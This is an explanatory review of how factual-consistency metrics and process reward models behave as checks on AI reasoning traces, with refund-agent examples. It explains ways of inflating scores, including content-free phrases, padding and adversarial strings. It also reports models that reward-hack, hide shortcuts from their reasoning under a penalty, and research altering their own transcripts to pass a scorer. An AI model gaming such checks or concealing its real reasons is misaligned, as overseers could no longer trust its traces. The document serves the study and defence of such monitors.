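Few of the older metrics can process a long document at once. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six metrics on science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and sets of computer science papers. Average source lengths ranged from about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens. Four of the six are familiar: AlignScore, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and the two versions of SummaC. The other two are UniEval, which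 uses a trained model to answer yes-or-no questions about the text, and BARTScore, which estimates how probable the summary's wording is given the source.

When a source is too long for the metric's input limit, a program converts every sentence to a vector and finds the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence. It adds a few neighbouring sentences to form snippets, and the metric scores the summary sentence against each snippet. The program then combines the scores as zero-shot SummaC does. If the search misses the right passage, the later steps can't recover it.

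Several metrics gave the original summaries very low scores, even though people had written them. On the science fiction stories, AlignScore averaged 0.18 and zero-shot SummaC averaged 0.13. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would block most of these summaries with either metric. MiniCheck averaged 0.56 on the stories with the full text, but no more than 0.19 with retrieved snippets, which suggests that retrieval was a major cause of the low scores.

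Larger snippets raised some scores much more than others. Adding two sentences on each side of the retrieved one raised AlignScore's average on the legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64, but SummaC-Conv's only from 0.33 to 0.34. Mujahid and colleagues take the higher scores as an improvement. They may be right, but they had no human labels for these summaries, and a longer snippet also gives a classifier more text that it could mistake for support.

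The team also looked at information-dense claims, which compress material from many parts of a source. They estimated density by a summary sentence's average similarity to every sentence in the source. Scores on the legal and science fiction texts fell as density rose, most steeply for AlignScore and BARTScore. MiniCheck and UniEval were steadier.

For the scientific summaries, by contrast, many metrics gave denser claims higher scores. This is probably because several papers repeat the same general point, so one snippet is enough to support it. In a court judgment or a story, the evidence for a general statement may be in ten different places. Agent traces contain many statements of this kind. "The customer meets all the conditions" could depend on the delivery record, the payment record and three clauses of the policy, and no single snippet would include them all. Some of the lower scores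 might be deserved, though, because broad claims may be wrong more often, and there were no human labels to check this.

### Rewording that keeps the meaning

A model can classify many benchmark examples without understanding them. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small neural network to predict human labels from shallow features only, including the share of the summary's word pairs and names that also appear in the source, the share of new words, and how much shorter the summary is than the source. They called examples "easy" if the network classified them correctly with high confidence, "hard" if it got them wrong (except where its confidence was very low), and "medium" otherwise.

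They then ran six metrics on each group: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini. All six had their highest AUC on the easy examples and did much worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv fell sharply on the medium group, while the other four fell less. This suggests that the metrics rely on the same shallow cues as the network. However, examples with wrong human labels would also tend to end up in the hard group, because a network that correctly recognises a supported summary looks mistaken if the label is wrong. Seo and colleagues found enough wrong labels in such datasets for this to explain some of the drop.

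A more direct test is to edit the summary and see how the score changes. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that people had marked as inconsistent and then minimally corrected. They also had a GPT-4 model make harmless edits to the faulty versions, such as paraphrasing, reordering sentences or using simpler words. A good metric should score the corrected version higher than the faulty one, and the harmless edits should barely change the score.

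Correcting errors in the summaries did not meaningfully improve their QuestEval or SummaC-Conv scores. UniEval and AlignScore scores responded to corrections, but they also changed too much after harmless edits. For most of the metrics, adding an irrelevant sentence copied from the source raised the score at least as much as fixing the error did. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently gave corrected summaries higher scores while staying fairly stable under the other edits.

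A copied sentence can raise the score of a metric that averages over sentences. The refund trace, with invented scores of 0.95 for four steps and 0.10 for the miscount, averaged 0.78. If the agent adds "The order was for one kettle", copied from the record and scored at 0.95, the average rises to 0.81 even though the miscount remains. The lowest step score stays at 0.10, so a gate that used it would not be affected.

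Mujahid and colleagues repeated the editing test on their long documents, using GPT-4o to make seven kinds of edit. The legal summaries were the least stable. The table gives average scores for the originals and for five of the edits.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Simplified | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
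| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The other two edits, swapping in synonyms and using a less varied vocabulary, changed every average except BARTScore's by 0.04 or less. Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore's average from 0.52 to 0.38, which would turn a pass into a fail at a threshold of 0.5. On the stories and the scientific papers, no edit except negation changed any average by more than 0.07. These averages slightly understate how much the scores changed, because a rise on one summary cancels a fall on another.

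### Is a negated sentence still the same sentence?

Scores fell most when negations were added to the summaries. GPT-4o was told to add them without changing the meaning, for example by changing "expensive" to "not inexpensive". MiniCheck's average dropped by more than half on the legal texts and from 0.56 to 0.30 on the stories. UniEval's average fell to between 0.32 and 0.39 in all three fields. If the rewritten summaries did keep their meaning, MiniCheck and UniEval had a serious weakness, though they were the steadiest metrics elsewhere.

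But many of the rewrites changed the meaning. In the example Mujahid and colleagues print, a correct statement that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluids was changed to say that they do not. An NLI model that compared the edited summaries with the originals flagged 54 to 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, but about 5% at most for any other edit. The team argues that a sentence can look contradictory by itself while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. That may be true of some sentences, but it doesn't fit the printed example, and MiniCheck was probably right to lower many of these scores.

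The shorter texts give better evidence of a problem. In an example from Ramprasad and Wallace, a writer "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day. In the rewrite, the writer fails to realise that the test was not on the day they thought, which is clumsy but equivalent. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to rewrites like this.

Metrics can also miss small wording changes that alter the meaning. In the medical test by Kwok and colleagues, a representative detector caught 82.4% of reversed comparisons, such as "higher" for "lower", and 76.5% of altered numbers, but only 58.8% of flipped negations. Changing "with" to "without" leaves every name and number in place, so the surface wording gives little sign of the error. Refund policies contain many negative conditions ("not refundable unless faulty"), so a gate for them needs some test cases where added negation leaves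 the meaning unchanged and others where a negation is flipped.

### Phrases that raise a score by themselves

If metrics respond to surface cues, a writer could add those cues on purpose. To find some, Ramprasad and Wallace collected each metric's highest-scoring summaries and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them. This led them to the sentence fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a full sentence that asserts success: "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

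Neither phrase contains any fact about the source. Yet replacing the whole summary with one of the phrases raised scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by more than 0.2 on average. Adding a phrase to the end of the summary raised them by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the errors had. The gain was often larger than that from replacing a weak summarization model with a much stronger one.

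Some individual cases, which the pair chose for effect, are more extreme:

| Metric | Original claim alone | Phrase alone | Claim with phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The UniEval and MiniCheck results match what averaging would produce. For MiniCheck, the mean of 0.005 and 0.98 is 0.49. The score for the claim itself, that water has a "structural memory", did not rise, so a gate on the lowest sentence score would still have rejected it. The SummaC-Conv and AlignScore results rose by more than averaging would explain, so the phrase must also have affected how those metrics scored the claim. A gate on the lowest score may not fully protect against this with those two metrics.

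GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly moved, presumably because a language model can recognise that the added sentence is empty.

### Where entailment metrics hold up well

These results don't mean that every other kind of metric is better than NLI. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) compared NLI models with similarity metrics on difficult pairs of texts. In each pair, one text is a correct paraphrase in different words, and the other stays close to the original wording but contains an error, such as a wrong name, number or pronoun. A metric that rewards similar wording tends to score the faulty text higher.

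In one pair, the original says that an organisation downgraded Mali to "not free", but the faulty version says that it downgraded Melissa. BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings of translations, scored the Melissa version at 0.834 and the correct paraphrase at 0.787. An NLI model scored the Melissa version at 0.030 and the correct paraphrase at 0.983.

Across the translation tests with a human reference, the two NLI models chose the correct text in 85.0% and 86.6% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for the best of the other metrics. On errors of meaning alone, both NLI models reached about 92%. Comparing summaries directly with their source was harder. The better NLI model was right 72% of the time, while the two other metrics were right 43% and 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The gap was narrower on a separate set of real summarization errors, where the NLI models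 scored 87 to 89% and the others scored 67 to 80%.

NLI models performed close to chance on typing errors and jumbled grammar, which matters for judging translations but little for checking a refund. Length was a bigger problem, which Chen and Eger blame on training data made up of short sentences. The same mismatch led Laban and colleagues to split texts for SummaC, yet splitting lowered accuracy here. SummaC's zero-shot method got 53% of the summary pairs right, while the same underlying NLI model got 72% right when given the whole text. Splitting had helped in SummaC's own tests, so neither approach is safe to adopt without testing it on the documents the gate will check.

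The findings of Chen and Eger and of Ramprasad and Wallace can both be right, because they address different questions. An NLI model can be good at distinguishing Melissa from Mali and still give a high score to an empty phrase. Like the earlier tests on pairs, *MENLI* shows only how a metric ranks two texts. Chen and Eger point out that even the ranking depends on the pairs. Another team had reported over 95% accuracy for the best translation metrics, using faulty texts that were easier to tell apart.

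### A judge's own knowledge

The prompted GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness. A consistency check should depend only on the source, but a language model can also draw on what it learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles rewritten to support a false claim. The model should score the false claim as supported by the rewritten article and the true claim as unsupported.

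The judge usually scored the supported false claim above the unsupported true one, but the gap between the two scores was smaller than with the genuine articles. It reversed the order in about 3% of cases, compared with only 0.2% when it put the unsupported claim first with genuine articles. A 3% error rate is low, and may well be worth accepting for a judge that resists padding. The smaller gap could matter more for a gate, because it leaves less room to set a threshold between the two scores.

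Shops often have rules that differ from common practice. If a policy counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date, a judge might apply the more common rule and approve a late refund. The gate's test set should include some of these unusual rules. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer judges may follow the source more closely.

Kwok and colleagues found that models made the reverse mistake, giving worse answers with a wrong medical passage than with no passage. The right verdict in that test depended on the medical facts, whereas with the rewritten articles it depended on the source. Telling a judge to trust the source more therefore can't fix both problems. A designer has to decide whether the gate should check agreement with the source or check whether the source itself is wrong, and the second check needs other evidence.

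### Are odd inputs a fair test?

Ramprasad and Wallace accept that their inputs may be unusual, but they argue that developers offer these metrics for any pair of source and summary, so there is no agreed definition of normal input that would exclude theirs. This answers a possible objection that no ordinary summary ends by announcing that it entails the document, and that any classifier will behave strangely on text unlike its training data.

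The reply is fair about the advertising, but it doesn't establish how often a metric would fail in practice. For a company that summarizes news, the average effect of "the document discusses" may hardly matter. Such phrases are less strange in reasoning traces. A model explaining a refund might write "this is consistent with the order record" or "the policy confirms this", and either could raise a score without adding evidence. The phrases matter even more if something, such as training against the metric, pushes the model towards a higher score.

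The harmless edits are easier to defend, because two agents may describe the same refund in different words, and so may one agent after an update. If a paraphrase can change AlignScore by 0.14 on average, an update that only changes the writing style could change the gate's block rate, and the shop might think the agent's reasoning had improved or got worse. But results from edited texts, like those from the inserted errors in GO FIGURE, are better for finding weaknesses than for estimating error rates.

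### Agent traces combine all three changes

An agent's trace may be long, concern an unfamiliar subject and mix prose with tool calls. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into real agent traces and asked 14 language models to find them. The errors included plans based on invented premises, wrong arguments to a tool and misread tool results. In a balanced test, the best accuracy was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. On factual passages with inserted errors, the best model reached about 84%.

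A model can check a factual passage from memory, but it has to follow an agent's record from step to step. Qiu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on such errors helped it recognise familiar patterns, but the improvement did not carry over reliably to new data. A checker trained on somebody else's agents may therefore be of limited use.

Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, used naturally occurring errors instead. Human reviewers examined 225 traces from agents that monitor industrial equipment. In one, a tool for detecting anomalies in a cooling system returned nothing, but the agent still reported anomalies. The reviewers found at least one such problem in 68.3% of the traces.

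An NLI model trained on these traces, with the earlier steps as premise and the current step as hypothesis, reached an AUC of 0.689. It had so few training examples that this result doesn't show how well NLI could do. A prompted judge did better, with an F1 of 0.855, but flagging every trace would have scored 0.812. The judge's precision and recall imply that it also flagged about half of the sound traces. Its prompt included the expected answer, which a live gate would not have.

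The judge was worst at identifying the errors that matter most when checking reasoning. Among traces that both it and the reviewers had flagged, it missed 15 of the 19 cases of faulty logic and 10 of the 13 references to something that had never happened. It did much better with skipped steps and wrong facts.

Even a good score on traces may have little to do with the reasoning in them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares detectors on original and altered traces across four benchmarks and five models, and finds that many detectors rely more on features of the final answer than on the steps before it. In the industrial traces, the best single predictor was a yes-or-no rating of whether the trace was clear and well justified, with an AUC of 0.908. Errors appeared in 94.3% of the traces that failed this rating and 9.1% of those that passed. Muddled writing is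 therefore a useful warning sign for these agents, though a different agent could still write clearly when it is wrong.

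## What happens when a model is trained or selected to pass the check?

A score that tracks quality on ordinary text can stop tracking it once a model is trained or selected for higher scores, an example of Goodhart's law. Metrics reward features that usually accompany good reasoning, such as an orderly layout, and they also make mistakes, such as giving high scores to content-free phrases. These faults do limited harm when they occur only by chance. But training or selection for high scores will keep whatever earns them, and a misleading phrase is often easier to produce than a correct calculation.

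### Choosing, retrying and training

The damage depends partly on how hard the process searches. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent handles a difficult kind of request correctly in 10% of attempts. A metric gives sound traces a score of 0.90 and faulty ones 0.30, except for the 2% of faulty traces whose wording happens to earn 0.99. The metric ranks a sound trace above a faulty one 98% of the time, which gives it an AUC of 0.98 that would look excellent in a published comparison.

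Best-of-n selection generates several attempts and keeps the one with the highest score on the metric. A single attempt is sound 10% of the time. Keeping the best of 4 raises this to 32%, and the best of 16 to 61%. With 100 attempts it falls to 16%, because at least one of them usually gets the highest score through lucky wording rather than sound reasoning.

A gate that retries until a trace passes applies less selection pressure, because it accepts the first trace that scores above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and independent attempts, about 85% of the accepted traces in this example would be sound whether the gate allowed 4 attempts or 100, although more retries would let more faulty traces through in total. The attempts stop being independent if the agent receives feedback on what was wrong, and it can then change the flagged sentence without fixing the reasoning.

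Training is a stronger pressure than best-of-n selection because it changes the agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent writes many answers, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Selection can only find wording that the agent already produces occasionally, whereas training can make the agent produce it every time. The AUC of 0.98 came from traces in which that wording was rare, so it can't be used to predict how well the metric will work on the retrained agent.

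### Process rewards under pressure

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested three process reward models (PRMs) under increasing pressure. Two are Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. The third, a 7-billion-parameter PRM from Qwen, looks for the first wrong step. To score a whole trace, the team used the last step's score for the Skywork models and the lowest step score for Qwen's.

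They began by editing mathematics solutions from ProcessBench without trying to maximize the score. Some edits changed only the style, while others damaged the logic or broke the link between the solution and the question. The table gives the average change in score for the two larger models.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
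| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in style barely affected either PRM's scores, which is an improvement on AlignScore's response to paraphrased legal summaries. The PRMs responded much less consistently to bad logic. Skywork's PRM barely lowered its score for a false assumption. Qwen's usually lowered its score sharply, but a substantial share of the corrupted solutions kept nearly their full score. The results for mismatched questions are harder to interpret, because the paper's text describes Skywork's PRM as better at detecting them, while the averages slightly favor Qwen's.

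Next, the team searched for short strings of text that raise the scores of faulty solutions. The search requires access to the PRM's internal calculations, which an agent wouldn't normally have, so it is closer to a worst case than to everyday use. The search worked very well on the smaller Skywork model, raising the average score for faulty solutions outside the search set from 0.305 to 0.924. On the larger one, the best result was a rise from 0.320 to 0.389.

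The attack failed on Qwen's PRM, whose average score fell from 0.287 to 0.245 with the longest strings. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the use of the lowest step score, since raising one step's score seems to lower another's. That may be right, but the test used only eight solutions for the search and eight to check the result. Even on the search set, the strings lowered Qwen's score, so the search may have worked badly on this model, and a better search might find a string that works.

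For the last test, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The score from the process reward model (PRM) was the only reward. The paper's main result is that rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, but the two training runs failed in different ways.

With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. The trained model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The model ended up writing only the same opening sentence for every problem, a promise to solve it step by step. That sentence makes no mathematical claim, so a PRM that checks for the first wrong step has no error to penalize.

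The PRM that had resisted the search for strings failed completely under training. A refund agent trained the same way might write "I have checked this request against the policy" and leave out the dates. Using the lowest step score helps against padding but doesn't protect against a trace with nothing to check. A gate would also need to require certain content, such as both dates and the number of days between them.

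The model in these runs could initially solve almost none of the problems, and its reward did not depend on its answers. The experiment therefore shows that scores can rise a lot without any gain in accuracy. It is weaker evidence about a capable model that is also rewarded for correct answers.

### How much of the gain was style?

To find out what the model had learned from Skywork's PRM, Tiwari and colleagues had the model's solutions to a later year's AIME problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average PRM score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing the trained model's solutions lowered it to 0.472. The team attributes this drop of 0.169, or 43% of the gain from training, to style.

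Most of the other 57% probably comes from features that rephrasing preserves, such as the number of steps or how sophisticated the methods look. Better reasoning is a less likely explanation because accuracy hardly moved during training. The 43% applies only to Skywork's PRM, since the model trained on Qwen's had nothing left to rephrase.

This result seems to conflict with the earlier test, in which rephrasing changed Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average. The tests used different sizes of the PRM, which may account for some of the difference. But a PRM can score ordinary styles about equally and still give higher scores to a style that rarely occurs in ordinary solutions. Training can lead a model to that style, while paraphrasing existing solutions probably won't produce it. A vendor's evidence that wording doesn't affect a metric's scores therefore applies only to text that nobody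 has optimized.

### Padding, order and confident wording

Even simple changes can move a PRM's score in the wrong direction. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems. It changed the solutions in three ways meant not to affect their correctness: adding steps that restate earlier ones, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and adding expressions of confidence. The table shows how often each change raised a solution's score by more than 10%.

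| PRM | Restatements added | Steps reordered | Confident wording added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Each PRM has its own weak point, so test results for one may not apply to another. RLHFlow's PRM looks the most stable, but its scores correlated only weakly with correctness (0.10, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for the other four).

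The effect of restatements follows largely from averaging, which Shihab and colleagues used for all five PRMs. If a trace has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and someone adds $m$ steps with an average of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$, the trace's score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r).$$

The average score rises whenever the added steps score above it, as the copied sentence about the kettle did in the refund trace. Under the lowest-score rule, an extra step can raise the result only by changing how the PRM scores later steps. Qwen's PRM might therefore do much better with the rule Tiwari and colleagues used for it.

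Altering solutions can also make scores less reliable while barely raising their average. Reordering steps cut the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correctness from 0.381 to 0.229, while the average score rose by only 0.021. Scores moved up and down for reasons unrelated to correctness, which makes any threshold less useful. Some of the drop in correlation may reflect solutions that reordering made invalid, since human reviewers found that 11.3% of the reordered solutions in a sample were no longer valid. The researchers filtered out such cases, but people had checked only 500 altered solutions in all.

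Shihab and colleagues tried simple defences on Math-Shepherd, but these caught few of the altered solutions. Taking the lower of the PRM's score and a prompted language model's score worked best, with an AUC of 0.72. It caught 19% of the padded solutions and 34% of the reordered ones, with false alarms on 5 to 6% of unaltered solutions. A check for scores outside the normal range caught none, because the altered solutions scored much like ordinary good ones. A company that watches its gate for suspiciously high scores could therefore miss this kind of drift entirely.

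### Can a PRM learn to resist?

Tiwari and colleagues recommend adversarial training, in which a PRM learns from examples designed to fool it. They also suggest combining step scores with a check on the final answer, and running a trial of reinforcement learning against any PRM before deploying it.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) had already built a version of the adversarial method, called APRM, in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. A language model, the generator, tries to turn a correct step into a wrong one that the process reward model (PRM) will accept. The generator earns 1 point if it succeeds, 0 if the PRM catches the error, and −1 if the altered step is still correct. The PRM earns 1 point for a right verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. As the two take turns training, the generator's errors get harder to spot. On a problem about dice, the generator first miscounted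 the odd faces and later took a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one.

To keep the PRM from forgetting older errors, half of its training steps are genuine and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator. A program checks whether an altered step is really wrong by comparing features such as its numbers and the order of its operations with a reference solution. This avoids the cost of human labels, but the program will sometimes misjudge a valid step that uses a different method.

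Juneja and colleagues used APRM to choose among up to five attempts by a solver at each step. They report that it made solvers 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average than the best existing PRM did, although a simple average of the results they list gives about 2.3. Either gain is useful, but choosing among so few attempts optimizes only weakly for the score.

APRM's reinforcement learning results are stronger evidence, and they conflict with those in *Reward Under Attack*. Training a 12-billion-parameter model on APRM's scores raised its accuracy on a set of school competition problems from 76.8% to 86.8%. Rewarding only correct final answers raised it to 80.0%, and using an ordinary PRM raised it to 83.0%. Process rewards therefore don't always lead to empty or overdecorated solutions, even without adversarial training.

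Differences in the models' initial ability probably explain much of the disagreement. A model that already solves three quarters of its problems produces plenty of sound solutions for a PRM to reward, while one that solves almost none can raise its score mainly by making its solutions look better. If so, process rewards would be most dangerous on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where people would most like help with checking. Differences in the PRMs and in the length of training could also matter.

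APRM still tended to miss errors where a theorem was applied without checking its conditions. In one case, a solver used a test for alternating series on a series that didn't alternate, and APRM accepted the step. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to invent errors of this type. The same mistake in a refund trace would be to apply the 30-day rule to an item that the policy excludes. Adversarial training protects best against errors that the adversary can produce. Juneja and colleagues also didn't test APRM against the string search or the long training runs that broke other PRMs.

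### When the trace hides the reason

Faulty reasoning can score well. A trace can also be unfaithful even when every step is sound, if something other than the stated reasoning produced the answer. Optimizing the trace can directly cause this.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

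During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who judged the run by its reasoning alone would have thought the model had improved a lot. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

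In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It was one small run, not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

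A metric that compares texts would probably give higher scores to traces that omit the real reason for a decision. Suppose a refund agent writes, "The customer threatened a bad review, so I'll approve this," and then adds some date arithmetic. A groundedness or validity check may well lower the trace's score because of the remark about the review. If training penalizes low scores, the easiest change is to drop the remark and keep approving the refunds. The trace then contains only the date arithmetic, scores better, and no longer gives a supervisor any reason to question the approval.

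*The Most Forbidden Technique*, an older commentary by thezvi, states the precaution as a rule that developers should train only on the output, never on the reasoning or the methods used to monitor it. It discusses OpenAI research which found that models under enough pressure learn to hide their intent in their reasoning. Process rewards break this rule by design, since they score the reasoning in order to change it. Juneja and colleagues show that a developer who followed the rule would give up several points of accuracy. Whether to follow it depends on whether anyone will need the trace as evidence later. A developer who only wants correct mathematics can check the answers, but a company whose gate relies on the traces has more to lose by training on them.

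### Rewarding only the answer

Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't make it faithful either. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 puzzles and other tasks, rewarding only correct answers. They then measured whether the models used their reasoning and whether somebody else could follow it.

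To test use, they cut a trace off at each point and made the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability of the original answer after $k$ of the trace's $T$ tokens, the causal importance of the trace is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two yes-or-no probabilities are. Suppose the refund agent is 97% likely to approve before it has written anything, and 98% likely after all five steps. The score would be close to zero, since the steps did almost nothing. A high score wouldn't make the steps right, since a faithful trace can still be wrong.

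To test clarity, Yu and colleagues removed the answer from the trace and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. They counted the trace as sufficient if the other model reached the same answer both times. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing.

In the main 3-billion-parameter model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which suggests that the model had largely settled on its answer before writing any reasoning. On a task of rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well.

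These models were small, and many of the tasks evidently didn't need written reasoning. On the tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, both measures reliably improved. A trace may therefore be more trustworthy when the model couldn't have found the answer without it. Many refund decisions are easy enough to make without written reasoning, so their traces are more likely to have played no part in the decision.

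Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was fine-tuning the model on a few worked explanations from a stronger model before the main training. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, fine-tuning on 64 examples raised causal importance to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65 by the end of training. The second was adding either measure to the reward, which improved the traces without lowering accuracy.

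A model rewarded for its sufficiency score could raise it just by copying the question into its reasoning. The team checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question before scoring, and the improvement remained. That rules out the most obvious trick in these runs, though models might find others with longer training. The result also complicates the rule against training on reasoning, because rewarding the model for relying on its trace had a very different effect from penalizing the trace's content.

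### A gate that was only meant for run time

A company that uses a metric only as a gate can still end up training on it unintentionally. Shihab and colleagues note that developers already use step scores for filtering and selection as well as for rewards. If the company stores each trace with its verdict, and a developer later fine-tunes the agent on the traces that passed, the verdicts become a training signal.

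Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests, and 100 of its traces are faulty. The gate catches 60 of these and passes the other 40, along with 855 of the 900 sound traces. The developer fine-tunes the next version on the 895 traces that passed, and for simplicity the new agent reproduces that mixture exactly. Its error rate falls from 10% to about 4.5%, but the remaining errors are all of the type that the gate misses. The gate's recall drops from 60% to zero, and it passes all of the next 1,000 traces, including about 45 faulty ones, compared with 40 before.

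The real effect would be less clear-cut, since the new agent would still make some errors that the gate can catch. But the direction should be similar, and it can happen without anyone changing the agent's weights. A team is doing best-of-n selection by hand if it rewrites the agent's instructions until more traces pass, or picks the new model with the highest pass rate.

Retries can also become training data. Each stored retry pairs a rejected trace with an accepted one for the same request, so a model can be trained to prefer the accepted one. This is useful if the agent corrected the count from 28 days to 33 and refused the refund. But if it only deleted "That is 28 days" and kept the conclusion, the model learns to leave out whatever the gate can check. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so a person or a separate calculation has to tell them apart before anyone uses the data.

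Some agents may try to pass a check even without being trained on it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that researched ways to alter their own transcripts while wrongly believing that a scorer would check how they had solved a task. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

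A gate's recall and false alarm rate therefore apply only to the version of the agent they were measured on. After an update, the company needs people to label a new sample of traces, including some that passed, because any faulty traces the gate has started to miss will be among those. The company should also ask its model supplier whether customers' logs go into training. If the supplier won't say, a rising pass rate could mean either that the agent has improved or that it has learned to get past the gate.

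## How many bad traces get through, and how many good ones are blocked?

A gate's recall and false alarm rate are not enough to tell a shop how many of its approved refunds are wrong, because the answer also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of all traces that are faulty, $r$ the gate's recall and $f$ its false alarm rate. The share of passing traces that are wrong is then

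$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The share of passing traces that are wrong is the number of faulty traces the gate misses divided by the number of all traces it passes. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong, and the gate has a recall of 82.9% and a false alarm rate of 17.3%. The gate misses 17 of the 100 faulty traces and passes 744 of the 900 sound ones, so 17 of the 761 passing traces, or 2.2%, are wrong. It also blocks 156 sound traces, nearly twice as many as the 83 faulty ones it catches.

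The same two rates would give very different results for other agents. If 1% of an agent's traces are faulty, 0.2% of those that pass are wrong. If 30% are faulty, 8.1% of those that pass are wrong. Badave and colleagues found problems in 68.3% of the traces they reviewed from industrial agents, and for agents like those it would be 31%. A vendor's figure for errors among passing outputs therefore means little unless the vendor also gives the agent's error rate.

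### What remains at a 1% false alarm rate

The two rates in this example come from Lynx-8B, a hallucination detector that Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested at Apple for *Reasoning's Razor*. Lynx-8B is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to judge whether an answer agrees with a supplied document. It writes out its reasoning and then a verdict, "PASS" or "FAIL". Its score is the probability it gives to "FAIL", so here a high score means a likely error. At the default threshold of 0.5, its accuracy averaged 83.0% over six datasets.

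Many services could not use a gate that blocks one sound answer in six. Chegini and colleagues argue that services often need a false alarm rate below 1%, because each false alarm rejects a legitimate request or triggers a needless retry. When the researchers raised the threshold until Lynx-8B flagged at most 1% of sound answers, its recall fell from 82.9% to 35.4%. For the agent with 100 faulty traces in 1,000, this threshold would let 65 through, and 6.8% of passing traces would be wrong.

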